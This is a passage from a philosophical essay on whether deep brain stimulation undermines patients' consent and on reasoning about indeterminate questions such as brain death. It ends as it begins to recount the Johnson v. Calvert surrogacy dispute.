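In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. While resetting the stimulator, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked the man to rate his well-being and anxiety out of ten. At one volt his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At four volts his well-being was 10, he had no anxiety and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He called five volts "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on three volts, which left both ratings about normal. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes the case in detail.

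The next day the man said that he felt fine but would like to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He and his colleagues argued that doctors need not go beyond established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks, just as patients don't decide how to set a pacemaker. Consent permits a doctor to give a treatment but doesn't oblige the doctor to do so, so Synofzik could refuse without judging the man's wish invalid or deciding whether it was his own.

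It is hard to say whether it was. He asked while the electrodes were stimulating his reward system at three volts, a day after he had experienced four. The wish could have come from the current, from his memory of the day before, or from the years of misery that had led him to surgery. His doctors could have turned the current down and asked again, but that would probably have brought back his anxiety, giving him an obvious reason to want more current.

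Nautilus also describes a case from 1986 that helps explain the caution. An American woman had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and could control the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed an irregular heartbeat and a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She presumably wanted the stimulation each time she pressed, but her family eventually pressured her into getting help.

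Rita Leggett's case differs because her implant predicted epileptic seizures rather than stimulating her brain. The predictions let her take medicine or go somewhere safe. She was diagnosed with epilepsy at three and barely left the house before the implant, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. With it, she felt like a new person. "We became one," she said of the device in the New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021). Then the company that made it ran out of money, and surgeons removed it although she wanted to keep it.

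In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) report interviews with her over six years. She said that she was more capable of acting while she had the device, and that she suffered lasting trauma after losing it. They suggest that removing the device may have infringed her rights by taking away capacities it had given her.

Leggett's wish to keep the implant was also an effect of the implant, since she could not have wanted to keep it without having had it. But that doesn't make the wish suspect, because the implant gave her a reason to want it, just as being able to see with her glasses gives someone a reason to keep them. So the fourth condition must exclude only the wishes that a treatment causes without giving the patient a reason, for example by acting directly on her motivation. Leggett's wish passes that test. The German man's might pass in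 part, since knowing how good four volts felt is a reason of sorts.

### Whose will should count

Suppose a patient is competent whether the stimulation is on or off. Doctors could act on her present wishes, but whether this works depends on what she says in each state.

| With the current off, she wants it | With the current on, she wants it | Result if her present wish decides |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | It stays on |
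| Off | Off | It stays off |
| Off | On | It stays as it was when someone first asked |
| On | Off | It changes every time someone asks |

The rule of following a patient's present wish is simple to apply when she gives the same answer with stimulation on and off. If she prefers whichever state she is in, a doctor can get either answer by choosing when to ask. If she always prefers the other state, the setting never becomes stable. In the 1986 case, following the woman's present wish would have meant letting her keep the button that controlled her stimulation.

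**The unstimulated patient decides.** This rule would give one answer in every row of the table, and it is what happened in the Dutch case. Its advantage is that the current isn't acting on the patient when she answers. However, her illness still is, and a severely depressed woman may refuse treatment because depression has convinced her that nothing will help. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) considers whether DBS could restore a freedom of will that depression has reduced. If it could, this rule would let the patient decide only in the less free of her two states. The rule also doesn't cover Leggett, whose device never stimulated her.

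**Both must agree.** The patient could have DBS only if she wanted it both with the stimulator on and with it off. This makes "off" the default whenever her answers differ, and for someone with Parkinson's disease, "off" can mean being unable to leave her bed. If doctors instead require agreement before they change the current setting, a patient who prefers whichever state she is in will stay in the one she started in, as she would if they followed her present wish. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the default, which the rule doesn't specify. A stimulator also has many settings. The German man's request was about three volts or four, and there is no clear reason to consult him at those two settings and not at two and a half.

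Before surgery, a patient could write a binding advance directive on what doctors should do if her wishes change. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes a strong version, the Ulysses contract, named after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. Some ethicists have proposed such contracts for people with bipolar disorder or addiction. Doctors would usually enforce the contract even if the patient later resisted, when she would most likely still be legally competent.

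Richter thinks that directives could help if a patient fell into an untreatable mania, but that if only her personality had changed, removing the device would be far too intrusive, even if she had asked for it beforehand. This seems right, and it means that a directive has the least authority when doctors most need one, which is when a competent patient disagrees with what she once wrote. A patient writing a directive also can't know what life with the device will be like. If Leggett had promised before her operation to give the implant back, she would have been promising to give up abilities she did not yet have.

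The Dutch patient had an advantage over anyone writing a directive before surgery, because he had already lived with the treatment for years when he made his choice. However, he may not have remembered or understood his mania well.

### How often DBS changes people

Philosophers have written about personality change after DBS much more than researchers have measured it. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, who also studied Leggett's case, reviewed the evidence with two colleagues. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 21 of the 64 papers they examined identified personality changes, and that they judged only 8 to give significant evidence. That is 12.5% of papers, which is easy to misread as 12.5% of patients. None of the eight studies had a control group. Gilbert and his colleagues concluded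 that the ethical literature may be relying on speculation, and worried that this could put patients off a useful treatment.

The literature still seems weighted toward commentary and reviews. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covered 77 works. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews and similar works, ten were interview studies, and only two contained original quantitative data.

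Pugh and colleagues accept that such changes are relatively rare, but they doubt that Gilbert's preferred trials could show what causes them. The current might change a patient directly, or it might relieve her symptoms, and the relief might then change how she lives. If she is more assertive only when the current is on, both explanations fit, because her tremor also stops only then. A proper comparison would need patients who had improved just as much without DBS, and few exist, because doctors usually offer DBS after other treatments have failed.

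They also think that the cause of a change matters less than whether the change is morally important. That may be true for deciding on treatment, but the cause matters a good deal for consent. A woman who wants to keep the stimulator because she can work again has a reason for wanting it, as Leggett did. If the current had created the wish directly, the fourth condition would fail.

The most useful measurements here come from Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*. Before surgery, they asked people with Parkinson's disease to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many named traits such as humour, optimism or sociability. The patients and their care partners (mostly spouses) then rated how strongly the patient showed those traits before surgery, and again six and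 twelve months afterwards. The researchers therefore judged the results by what patients had cared about when they consented.

On average, the ratings rose. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 showed a meaningful increase in at least one trait and 4 a meaningful decrease. Care partners reported similar numbers. "Meaningful" meant a change of at least one standard deviation, which a family might not notice. The study had no control group and took place at one hospital, but it followed patients from before surgery, while many earlier studies relied on retrospective interviews.

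A smaller study from 2025, *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, is less reassuring. It included 17 people treated with DBS and 15 treated with pumps that deliver levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease. Patients and relatives reported lower conscientiousness and higher neuroticism overall, though the size of the changes varied between treatments. Since pump patients were included, the electrodes can't be the whole explanation.

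Drugs can make it hard to isolate the effects of stimulation, for example on impulsiveness. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) found in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that most studies report fewer impulse-control disorders after surgery than before. But patients often take less dopamine medication after surgery, and that may explain some of the improvement. Experiments that compare the same patients with the current on and off give more mixed results.

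*Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a December 2025 review, describes personality changes after DBS as "not the norm" and typically mild and temporary, which fits most of the evidence. The Dutch patient's case shows what can happen, but it is little evidence of what a typical patient should expect.

### Adaptive stimulation

A conventional stimulator delivers current continuously at a setting the doctor has chosen, while an adaptive one records brain activity and adjusts the current itself. In Parkinson's disease, it usually tracks beta waves, a rhythm linked to the symptoms. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's is now commercially available, according to the *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026).

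The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that a third dropped out of the analysis because they couldn't tolerate the adaptive mode or their brain signals weren't good enough. Forty-three chose to stay on the adaptive mode for longer follow-up. In a smaller 2025 study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients spent two weeks on each kind of stimulation. Their overall well-being was better on the adaptive kind, and six kept it, but the patients knew which mode they were on.

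These results cover symptoms, well-being and tolerability, so they don't show whether adaptive devices change personality more or less than conventional ones. They do show that researchers readily treat a patient's decision to continue as a sign of success. That is reasonable when the aim is smoother movement, because moving better is an ordinary reason to keep using the device. It would be less reasonable for a device that adjusts mood, because the device itself might make the patient want to continue. CURE Epilepsy's *Epilepsy Brain Implant Does Not Transform Patients' Sense of Self or Personality* (2021) reports that a study of one self-adjusting epilepsy implant found no change in patients' personality or self-perception.

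Adaptive stimulation also makes it harder to question the patient both with and without stimulation. A doctor can switch a conventional device off and on and compare the patient's answers. With an adaptive device, "on" covers a range of currents that may change during the conversation. Richter discusses an imagined patient, Cora, whose implant treats her depression automatically. At a funeral she ought to feel sad, but the device can detect only her brain activity, and researchers find it hard to distinguish ordinary grief from depression on that basis. Cora might leave the funeral cheerful without knowing whether the feeling was her own or produced by the implant. Richter would like the device to ask her first, but admits that this is impractical if it has to act several times a day.

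Asking patients might not be enough to establish consent. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about personality or identity. They thought the hardest situations would involve patients who do not recognise that their mental state is harming them.

### Drugs, depression and love

An obvious objection is that many things change what people want, including antidepressants and depression itself. A man who falls in love may want to move to a country he had never thought about, and nobody says that his consent to marriage is invalid because love produced it. Leentjens and colleagues conclude that DBS raises no essentially different ethical questions from drugs or psychotherapy. They add that most people have to revise their idea of themselves at some point, such as after a divorce or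 a partner's death.

Some might argue that DBS raises a special worry because it can change people so quickly. In 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg's first DBS patient, who had severe depression, suddenly felt a great calm during the operation, which vanished when the team turned the electrode off. A sudden change gives someone less time to test new wishes against the rest of her life than a gradual one would. But a stroke can be just as sudden, and some people fall in love in a weekend. Speed is a good reason to wait before making a large decision, whether the change came from DBS or something else.

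Because DBS is reversible, it is safer than destroying brain tissue, and doctors can find out what the patient wants with the stimulator on and off. But reversibility also creates the conflict between those wishes, since irreversible surgery leaves only one set to consult. Drugs are reversible too, but as Pugh and colleagues point out, they wear off. Someone who takes a pill every morning often decides to continue after the last dose has faded. A stimulator keeps running until somebody stops it, so a patient may never reconsider DBS except under its influence.

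The most important difference seems to be that someone else controls the stimulation. As Leentjens and colleagues note, patients can skip a pill without asking anyone, but they depend largely on a doctor to set the stimulator. The doctor who needs a patient's consent can therefore alter the state in which she gives it. A lover can try to persuade, but he can't set how much he is loved before asking for an answer. Companies whose software shapes its users' preferences have some of this power, but they can't use it nearly as precisely.

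Even so, the difference is one of degree. A doctor who sedates an agitated patient and then asks for a signature has similar control, and a patient given a levodopa pump may change as much as one with electrodes. So Leentjens and colleagues are probably right that DBS doesn't raise an entirely new kind of question. But this means only that the fourth condition could already fail before DBS existed. People rarely had to notice, because they couldn't easily restore the patient's earlier will and ask the patient again.

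### Where consent is valid and where the question is open

For most DBS patients, consent is as valid as it is for any other operation. A man with Parkinson's disease wants to button his own shirt whether or not the current is on, and any wishes he wrote down before surgery would be the same, so nobody has to choose which of his wishes to follow.

Consent can also remain valid after some changes in personality. Pugh and colleagues distinguish changes in behaviour from changes in values, and cite Sanneke de Haan and colleagues' interviews with OCD patients. Some felt DBS had made them more themselves, and others disliked certain new habits, but they didn't think their values had changed. A patient who talks more than she used to can still judge the treatment by what she cared about before, but she loses that standard if the stimulation has changed what she cares about.

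Other cases are difficult only because facts are missing. The German man's doctors could have learned more about his wish for extra current by checking whether the wish lasted several months, or whether it remained when something other than the stimulator controlled his anxiety. The Dutch man's doctors could have asked him again with the current turned down, after some time on the ward.

No such test would help with the following case. Ruth has a tremor but no mental illness, and DBS steadies her hands. It also makes her bolder and less attached to her family. She is glad of the change and wants to keep it when the current is on, but when it is off, she would rather shake than become that person again. Psychiatrists find her competent in both states. She has lived in each for months and remembers both clearly, and nobody is pressuring her. No lower setting stops the tremor without changing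 her, and she left no instructions.

The stimulator should be turned off if Ruth's unstimulated wish decides, and left as it is if her present wish does. A rule requiring both wishes to agree gives no answer until someone chooses a default for when they conflict. All three rules give the same answer for an ordinary patient who wants the same thing throughout, so ordinary practice gives no reason to prefer one of them. It is indeterminate whether Ruth consents to continued stimulation. Her doctor can't avoid the question by doing nothing, because the stimulator will be either on or off when she goes home.

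## What "indeterminate" means

Ruth's doctor has all the facts and still can't say whether she consents. But people get stuck on hard cases for several reasons, some of which can apply even when the question has an answer.

### Four ways to be stuck

People often disagree because they don't know a relevant fact. Jahi McMath's doctors and Alan Shewmon, for example, disagreed about whether her brain could still support some awareness, and a better test might have settled the question.

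Moral disagreement can continue even when everyone has the facts. Two sisters may agree that their father is alive and will never wake, yet disagree about whether to keep feeding him through a tube. They mean the same thing by "alive", and one of them may be wrong about what they owe him.

A third source of trouble is ordinary vagueness. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, gives the example of a noisy party in a neighbourhood with no rules about noise. The noise is acceptable at 8 p.m. and wrong at 3 a.m., but there is no millisecond at which it becomes wrong. A party that is noisy until 11:30 may be a borderline case. "Dead" is vague too, since dying takes time and nobody can name the second at which it ends.

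People can't classify the brain-dead patient on a ventilator because a presupposition of "dead" has failed, not because she is halfway along a scale like this. If neighbours choose midnight as the limit for noise, they separate parties that are almost alike, and 11:50 would have done nearly as well. But choosing between the heart and the brain as the test for death changes the status of a whole class of patients. Time also settles most borderline cases, since the party eventually becomes clearly too late, but the patient may stay as she is for months.

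A candidate rule for a concept fits all the settled cases, meaning those on which competent users agree, and gives an answer in the new case. A question is indeterminate if acceptable candidate rules disagree about it and no further fact, use or purpose decides between them. A missing fact or a moral disagreement isn't enough to make a question indeterminate. Borderline cases can also meet this definition, because 11 p.m. and midnight may both be acceptable limits.

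### One word for two things

A famous example comes from physics. Newton's followers believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. Einstein's theory implies that no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, m, gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it grows with the body's speed v:

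m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. At 60% of that speed, a body's relativistic mass is 25% greater than its rest mass. At the speed of an airliner, the difference is less than one part in a trillion, so physicists before Einstein had no reason to distinguish the two quantities.

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that no fact settles whether Newton's word "mass" meant relativistic mass or rest mass, and that the word partially denoted both. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among arguments that reference is indeterminate, but describes it as less sweeping than those that apply to all language.

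On Field's account, a Newtonian's sentence about mass is true if it is true of both relativistic mass and rest mass, false if it is false of both, and indeterminate otherwise. "A body with more mass needs more force to accelerate it" is true of both. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, and "mass is the same for every observer" is true only of rest mass, so each is indeterminate. But joining them with "and" produces a sentence that is false of both. Newtonians could therefore state many truths about mass even though their theory of it contained a mistake.

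Some philosophers hold that "mass" has always referred to a single quantity. They would have to explain what made it refer to that quantity rather than the other, given that Newton's measurements fitted both equally well.

Joseph Camp's book *Confusion* (2002) has a simpler case. Fred owns an ant colony and thinks it contains one big ant, which he calls Charley. It actually contains two, which he has never noticed together. If both ants are black, Field's method makes "Charley is black" true. If only one has a damaged leg, "Charley has a damaged leg" is indeterminate. Camp declined to call Fred's statements true or false, and looked for another way to judge whether Fred reasons well. Either way, once Fred sees both ants, he can learn everything about them without finding out which one was Charley.

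### Truth under every candidate rule

Field's method works for concepts in general. Logicians call it supervaluationism, and Bas van Fraassen and Kit Fine developed versions of it in the 1960s and 1970s. Robert Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, uses the word "sharpenings" for what are here called acceptable candidate rules. (He is not the Bernard Williams who wrote about Guy Fawkes.) If R is the set of acceptable candidate rules, a sentence is:

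- determinately true if it is true under every rule in R
- determinately false if it is false under every rule in R
- indeterminate if it is true under some rules in R and false under others.

The table applies three candidate rules for "dead" to four patients. Under the circulation rule, people are dead if and only if their circulation has permanently stopped. The whole-brain rule requires instead that their entire brain has permanently stopped working, and the consciousness rule requires that they have permanently lost the capacity for consciousness. Among the patients, Vera is brain-dead and on a ventilator, and Una is permanently unconscious but breathes unaided.

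| Patient | Circulation rule | Whole-brain rule | Consciousness rule | "This patient is dead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | Alive | Alive | Alive | Determinately false |
| Cold corpse | Dead | Dead | Dead | Determinately true |
| Vera | Alive | Dead | Dead | Indeterminate |
| Una | Alive | Alive | Dead | Indeterminate |

Many sentences about Vera and Una are still determinately true:

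- "Vera is dead or she is not dead." This holds under every rule, although neither half is determinately true.
- "If Una is dead, so is Vera." Only the consciousness rule makes Una dead, and it makes Vera dead too. The reverse, "if Vera is dead, so is Una", is indeterminate because it fails under the whole-brain rule.
- "If Vera's circulation stops for good, she will be dead."
- "At most three of these four patients are dead." The number is one, two or three, depending on the rule.

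The indeterminacy doesn't affect sentences without the word "dead", such as "Vera will never wake up". So people who can't say whether Vera is dead can still reason about her and catch each other's mistakes. For example, a doctor who counted Una as dead and Vera as alive would be wrong under all three rules.

The results depend on which rules are acceptable. Under American law, which accepts either the circulatory or the whole-brain standard, Vera is dead and Una is alive. Someone could also object to the consciousness rule on non-legal grounds. Long before ventilators, people called unconscious patients alive if they were warm and breathing. If that was a settled case, the consciousness rule is wrong about it and should be removed from the table, which makes Una determinately alive. Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody then could tell that such a patient would never wake. The objection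 still seems fairly strong, and it makes Una's case less clearly indeterminate than Vera's. Vera's case would remain indeterminate without the consciousness rule, because the other two rules give different results for her.

### The islanders' bird

People now call patients like Vera dead without much hesitation, but that doesn't show that the old concept covered them all along. A story by the philosopher Mark Wilson (1982) illustrates why. The inhabitants of an isolated island have the word "bird" but have never seen an aircraft. If the first one they see is flying overhead, they call it a bird, since it has wings and flies. If they first find it crashed in the jungle, with people living in it, they don't. In both cases, they feel they are using the word as they always have.

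Their earlier use of "bird" was the same in both versions, so it can't have determined which answer was right; the order in which they met the cases did. Similarly, Henry Beecher's belief that his Harvard committee had only changed the criteria for death is weak evidence that the concept stayed the same. He might have been just as sure that the concept hadn't changed if doctors had first met such patients in maternity wards, where their bodies were sustaining pregnancies, and had gone on calling them alive.

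Ordinary vagueness can produce the same effect, as a simple model from Williams shows. In the model, 99 borderline colour patches run from red to orange, and there are 100 equally acceptable places to put the boundary. Someone who sees only the 91st patch will call it red under 9 of the 100 boundaries, so the chance of "red" is 9%. Someone who starts at the red end and calls the first 90 patches red has ruled out 90 boundaries. Nine of the remaining ten make the next patch red, so the chance is now 90%. Williams notes that real people may not behave quite like this. For example, after switching to "not red", they sometimes go back and reclassify earlier patches.

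### A hidden boundary

Epistemicists, most prominently Timothy Williamson, hold that questions like these have answers. They think every vague word has a sharp boundary, which depends on how the whole community uses the word. We can't know where the boundary is, because slightly different usage would have moved it. A person who guessed it correctly could therefore easily have been wrong, and a lucky guess isn't knowledge. On this view, Vera is either dead or alive, but nobody can find out which.

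Epistemicism would make decisions easier to think about. Williams explains in *Indeterminate Oughts* that indeterminacy would then be one more source of uncertainty, like poor memory or unreliable testimony. Vera's doctor could put a probability on her being alive and weigh the consequences.

But people who know all the facts about Vera don't seem to be like someone waiting for a test result. Her brother can hope the scan was wrong. But if he accepted the scan and still hoped she was alive, it is hard to see what he would be hoping for.

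Williams also describes a problem that arises when it is indeterminate what someone ought to do. Suppose you could give a bag of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity, and can't say which would be better. If you were uncertain in the ordinary way and the two options had equal expected value, adding a penny to one of them should settle the choice. Ruth Chang observed that such a small addition doesn't settle hard choices between different values.

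Moral words cause a further difficulty for epistemicism. In a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, Earth has a twin planet whose people use "permissible" to guide action and assign blame, just as we do. What people call permissible depends on consequences on Earth, but on Kant's categorical imperative on the twin planet. A visitor would probably think the two peoples disagree about what is permissible, not that they mean different things by the word. If the visitor is right, large changes in usage don't change what "permissible" refers to. Small changes presumably don't either, in which case Williamson can't explain our ignorance of the word's boundary by saying that slightly different usage would have moved it.

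This argument is weaker against an epistemicist about "dead", since a community that used "dead" only for cold bodies might well mean something different by it. The epistemicist must still explain how usage made either the heart or the brain the criterion for death when it fitted both equally well.

### Moral facts that select a rule

A moral realist, who thinks that there are moral truths independent of what anyone believes, can reply that moral facts may favour one rule for "dead" even if usage fits three. Perhaps consciousness is what matters about being alive, and people who used the heart as a guide were tracking consciousness without knowing it. The twin planet thought experiment supports this reply because it suggests that a moral word can keep the same reference when its usage varies.

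The reply works best for questions that are already moral. There may well be a right answer to whether surgeons may take Vera's heart, but it doesn't follow that there is one to whether she is dead, because different rules might be morally correct for different purposes. Loss of consciousness could be enough to justify stopping the ventilator, while burial should wait until the heart has stopped. A realist could then answer every practical question about Vera without settling whether she is dead.

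Moral facts may also leave some questions unsettled. In a passage that Williams quotes, the moral realist Derek Parfit wrote that some questions "have no answer", and thought this might be true of some normative questions. A community with an absolute duty to keep promises would still have borderline promises, such as one somebody slurred at a party after several drinks.

Someone who accepts the realist reply has reason to keep thinking about what matters, since more reflection could reveal the right rule. The reply is less help to a doctor who must act today. The doctor could treat the competing rules as possibilities and average over them. An outcome worth 1 if Vera is alive and 0 if she is dead would then be worth 0.5 at even odds, so a safe alternative worth 0.8 would be better. Williams thinks averaging is appropriate for uncertainty about facts but not about moral principles. If the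 doctor's uncertainty is moral, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and the doctor doesn't know whether the safe alternative is better. Williams leans towards treating an epistemicist's uncertainty as factual, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

### Empty questions

Parfit's view about personal identity suggests a different response. He compared people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club, or a new one just like it? Someone who knows everything that happened may still have no answer, even though there is nothing more to find out. Parfit calls this question "empty" because the possible answers only describe the same events in different ways.

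In the passage that Williams quotes, Parfit rejects the assumption that a man must be either bald or not bald. The candidate-rule method keeps that assumption, since each rule makes the man one or the other. The difference affects how people should reason. Williams argues that if neither "Vera is dead" nor "Vera is not dead" is true, a rational person should have no confidence in either, so Vera's doctor would have no odds to work with.

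Parfit would advise the doctor to stop asking whether Vera is dead and ask instead whether she will ever wake and whether anything can benefit her. That is sensible advice for deciding how to treat her. But while the club's members can usually leave their question unanswered, courts and hospitals need an answer about Vera. Calling the question empty explains only why more investigation won't give them one.

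### Acting without an answer

Williams starts from a case similar to Anna's. Alpha is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, that will change him so much that it is indeterminate whether the man who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him a deal: if Alpha pays about 100 dollars now, which he would otherwise spend on a party, Omega will receive thousands. The table gives Williams's illustrative values for each choice. The last row is a variant in which Alpha gets a small bonus for letting a coin decide.

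| Alpha's choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject the offer | +10 | −90 |
| Flip a coin | +56 | −94 |

If Alpha merely had a 50% chance of surviving, he could average the values in each row. Investing would be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But whether he survives is indeterminate, so there is no hidden fact to assign odds to. In Williams's theory, an act is permissible if it is best under at least one acceptable rule, so Alpha may either invest or reject.

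Williams adds that he should choose at random, with chances that match the share of rules favouring each act. This is hard to apply to "dead". Vera is dead under two of the three rules in the earlier table, and under three of four if we add a brainstem rule, although nothing about her has changed. Williams allows some rules to carry more weight than others, but someone would have to justify the weights.

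Alpha must also be consistent. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. If he accepts, he loses 50 dollars whoever Omega is. Williams's solution is that once Alpha has acted on one rule, he should ignore rules that would have condemned the act. A hospital would make Alpha's mistake if it stopped Vera's antibiotics because she is dead and then refused to let her donate organs because she is alive. Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, arguing that no norm of rationality essentially concerns how a person's states at different times fit together. Even if she is right, a hospital has an ordinary reason to be consistent, because families rely on what it has already told them.

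Surprisingly, the theory forbids compromise. Williams imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death who could receive excellent but expensive treatment, cheap but mediocre treatment, or no treatment. If her doctors were only uncertain whether she was alive, the cheap treatment might be a reasonable hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether she is alive, the expensive treatment is best under a rule that counts her as alive, and no treatment is best under a rule that counts her as dead. The cheap treatment is not best under any rule, so her doctors may not choose it.

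This assumes that the value of treating Vera depends on whether she counts as alive. In her case, it mostly depends on facts that are the same under every rule, such as the fact that treatment will keep her heart beating but will never wake her. A doctor who cares about those facts can rank the options without deciding whether she is dead, and the ranking may include a compromise. Williams's theory is more relevant when someone's duty is stated using the indeterminate word, as when a surgeon must follow the dead donor rule.

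The theory also implies that Alpha should not flip the coin, because investing is better than flipping if Omega is Alpha, and rejecting is better if he is not. Dougherty points out that when two people have equal claims to something, we typically prefer a coin to an arbitrary choice. He suggests that this is because everyone can see that the coin is unbiased, whereas people who choose arbitrarily may favour themselves without knowing it. This worry about bias seems more important for moral decisions than Williams's calculation, since Alpha's choice, as far as he is concerned, matters only to him. A transplant surgeon who arbitrarily decides that Vera is dead, for example, gets a heart to transplant. It would be strange for a hospital to flip a coin for each patient, but people with no stake in the outcome can choose a rule in advance.

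Whichever option someone chooses, it is hard to say whether they deserve blame. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams argues that critics can't condemn the choice without relying on one of the disputed rules, so no one can criticise the person neutrally. Dougherty thinks some discomfort is still appropriate, like that of a driver who has felt a bump in the road and doesn't know whether it was the neighbour's pet. Ruth's doctor might feel this discomfort whichever way the stimulator is set.

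Sometimes we can avoid the problem by choosing a clear case. Williams imagines that he has promised to bring something blue and has only a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork to choose from. Bringing the fork might count as keeping the promise, but it is more sensible to bring the spoon. Similarly, a surgeon who could take a kidney from either of two donors should prefer one who is dead under every acceptable rule.

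When no such option exists, people may be able to settle the question by agreement. Dougherty's neighbours can make midnight parties permissible by agreeing to them, because only they have claims against the noise, and they can waive those claims. He contrasts this with abortion when it is indeterminate whether the foetus is a person. A community can bind itself not to perform such abortions, but it can't make them determinately permissible, because the moral reasons against them don't come from claims that its members could waive. Vera's case falls between these two. If she is alive, the claim not to be killed is hers, so her doctors and her legislature can't waive it. But unlike a foetus, she may have said what she wanted while she was well.

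## Telling a concept that survives from one that breaks

Few inventions put anyone in the position of Vera's doctor. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Lane (2025) uses Robert Baker's example of the refrigerator to show that a technology can change people's habits without disturbing their concepts. The refrigerator ended daily ice deliveries, but people still knew what it meant to keep milk fresh. The ventilator disturbed both habits and concepts. Hospitals and legislatures would like to know which kind of technology they are dealing with, preferably before it is used on patients.

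### Four questions

The cases of death, copying and consent suggest four questions to ask about a concept and a technology:

1. What do people use the concept to decide? For "dead", the list includes when to stop treatment and whether surgeons may take a heart.
2. What condition lets a single rule serve all these uses?
3. Does the technology remove that condition? If it doesn't, the concept is intact.
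4. If it does, does the purpose of the concept still select one answer? If so, the concept is intact for this case. If not, the question is indeterminate.

The condition a concept presupposes can be hard to find because people rarely state it. One way to find it is to take two uses of the concept and ask what would make someone want a different answer for each. If a patient's heart could keep beating without her brain, a surgeon might want to call her dead while her family wanted to call her alive. So "dead" presupposes that the heart and brain fail together. If a suggested condition already fails in some settled cases without causing trouble, the concept doesn't presuppose it.

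A concept's purpose may determine the answer for one use of the concept but not for another, so people should ask the last question separately for each use.

### Cases that come out intact

Suppose a man kills his business partner by flying an armed drone into her office from another continent. People use "murder" to decide whom to punish, how severely, and whom to keep away from others. One rule can guide all three decisions because each depends on whether somebody deliberately and unlawfully caused a death. Killers have usually been near their victims, but the concept doesn't presuppose nearness, since people already called it murder when a killer sent poison by post. The police may struggle to find the pilot, and two countries may both want to try him, but neither problem casts doubt on whether he committed murder.

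A weapon that selects its own targets is a harder case. *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, by Hillenbrink and Löhr, lists autonomous weapons among the technologies that challenge existing concepts, in this case responsibility. Suppose such a weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier and kills him. The concept of murder is probably still intact, since nobody meant to kill a farmer. But people use "responsible" to decide whom to blame, who should pay the farmer's family and who must prevent the next mistake, and these may now be three different people. The concept can survive this, because courts already divide responsibility this way after plane crashes. It would break only if some use of it required a single responsible person and nothing determined who that was.

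Electronic signatures are a simpler case because they leave the concept of a promise intact. People use the concept to decide what someone owes, who can insist on it and who can release her. One rule can settle all three questions because the person promising deliberately shows someone else that she is binding herself. A borrower does this whether she clicks "I agree" or signs in ink. Ink was never necessary, since people have always made promises aloud. It may be unclear whether the borrower or her son clicked the button, but that is a question of fact, not a problem with the concept. She may not have read the terms, but that was just as common with small print on paper.

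Bypass surgery removes a condition that people once relied on. For most of history, a heart that had stopped for an hour never started again, but surgeons now usually stop the patient's heart during a bypass while a machine circulates her blood. Someone who held that a stopped heart always means death would have to say that she died at nine and came back to life at ten. Nothing we use the concept of death for supports saying this. Her doctors should keep treating her, her husband isn't a widower, and nobody may take her organs. In some operations on the aorta, surgeons also cool the patient and turn off the pump, so for perhaps twenty minutes she has neither circulation nor measurable brain activity. She still doesn't count as dead for any of these purposes, because she is expected to wake up.

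### Motherhood after gestational surrogacy

In January 1990 a Californian nurse, Anna Johnson, agreed to carry a child for Mark and Crispina Calvert. Crispina had had a hysterectomy but still produced eggs. Doctors placed an embryo made from her egg and Mark's sperm in Johnson's womb, an arrangement called gestational surrogacy. The Calverts were to pay Johnson $10,000 in instalments. The two sides fell out, and in July Johnson threatened to keep the child unless they paid the balance. Both sides had sued before Johnson gave birth in September.

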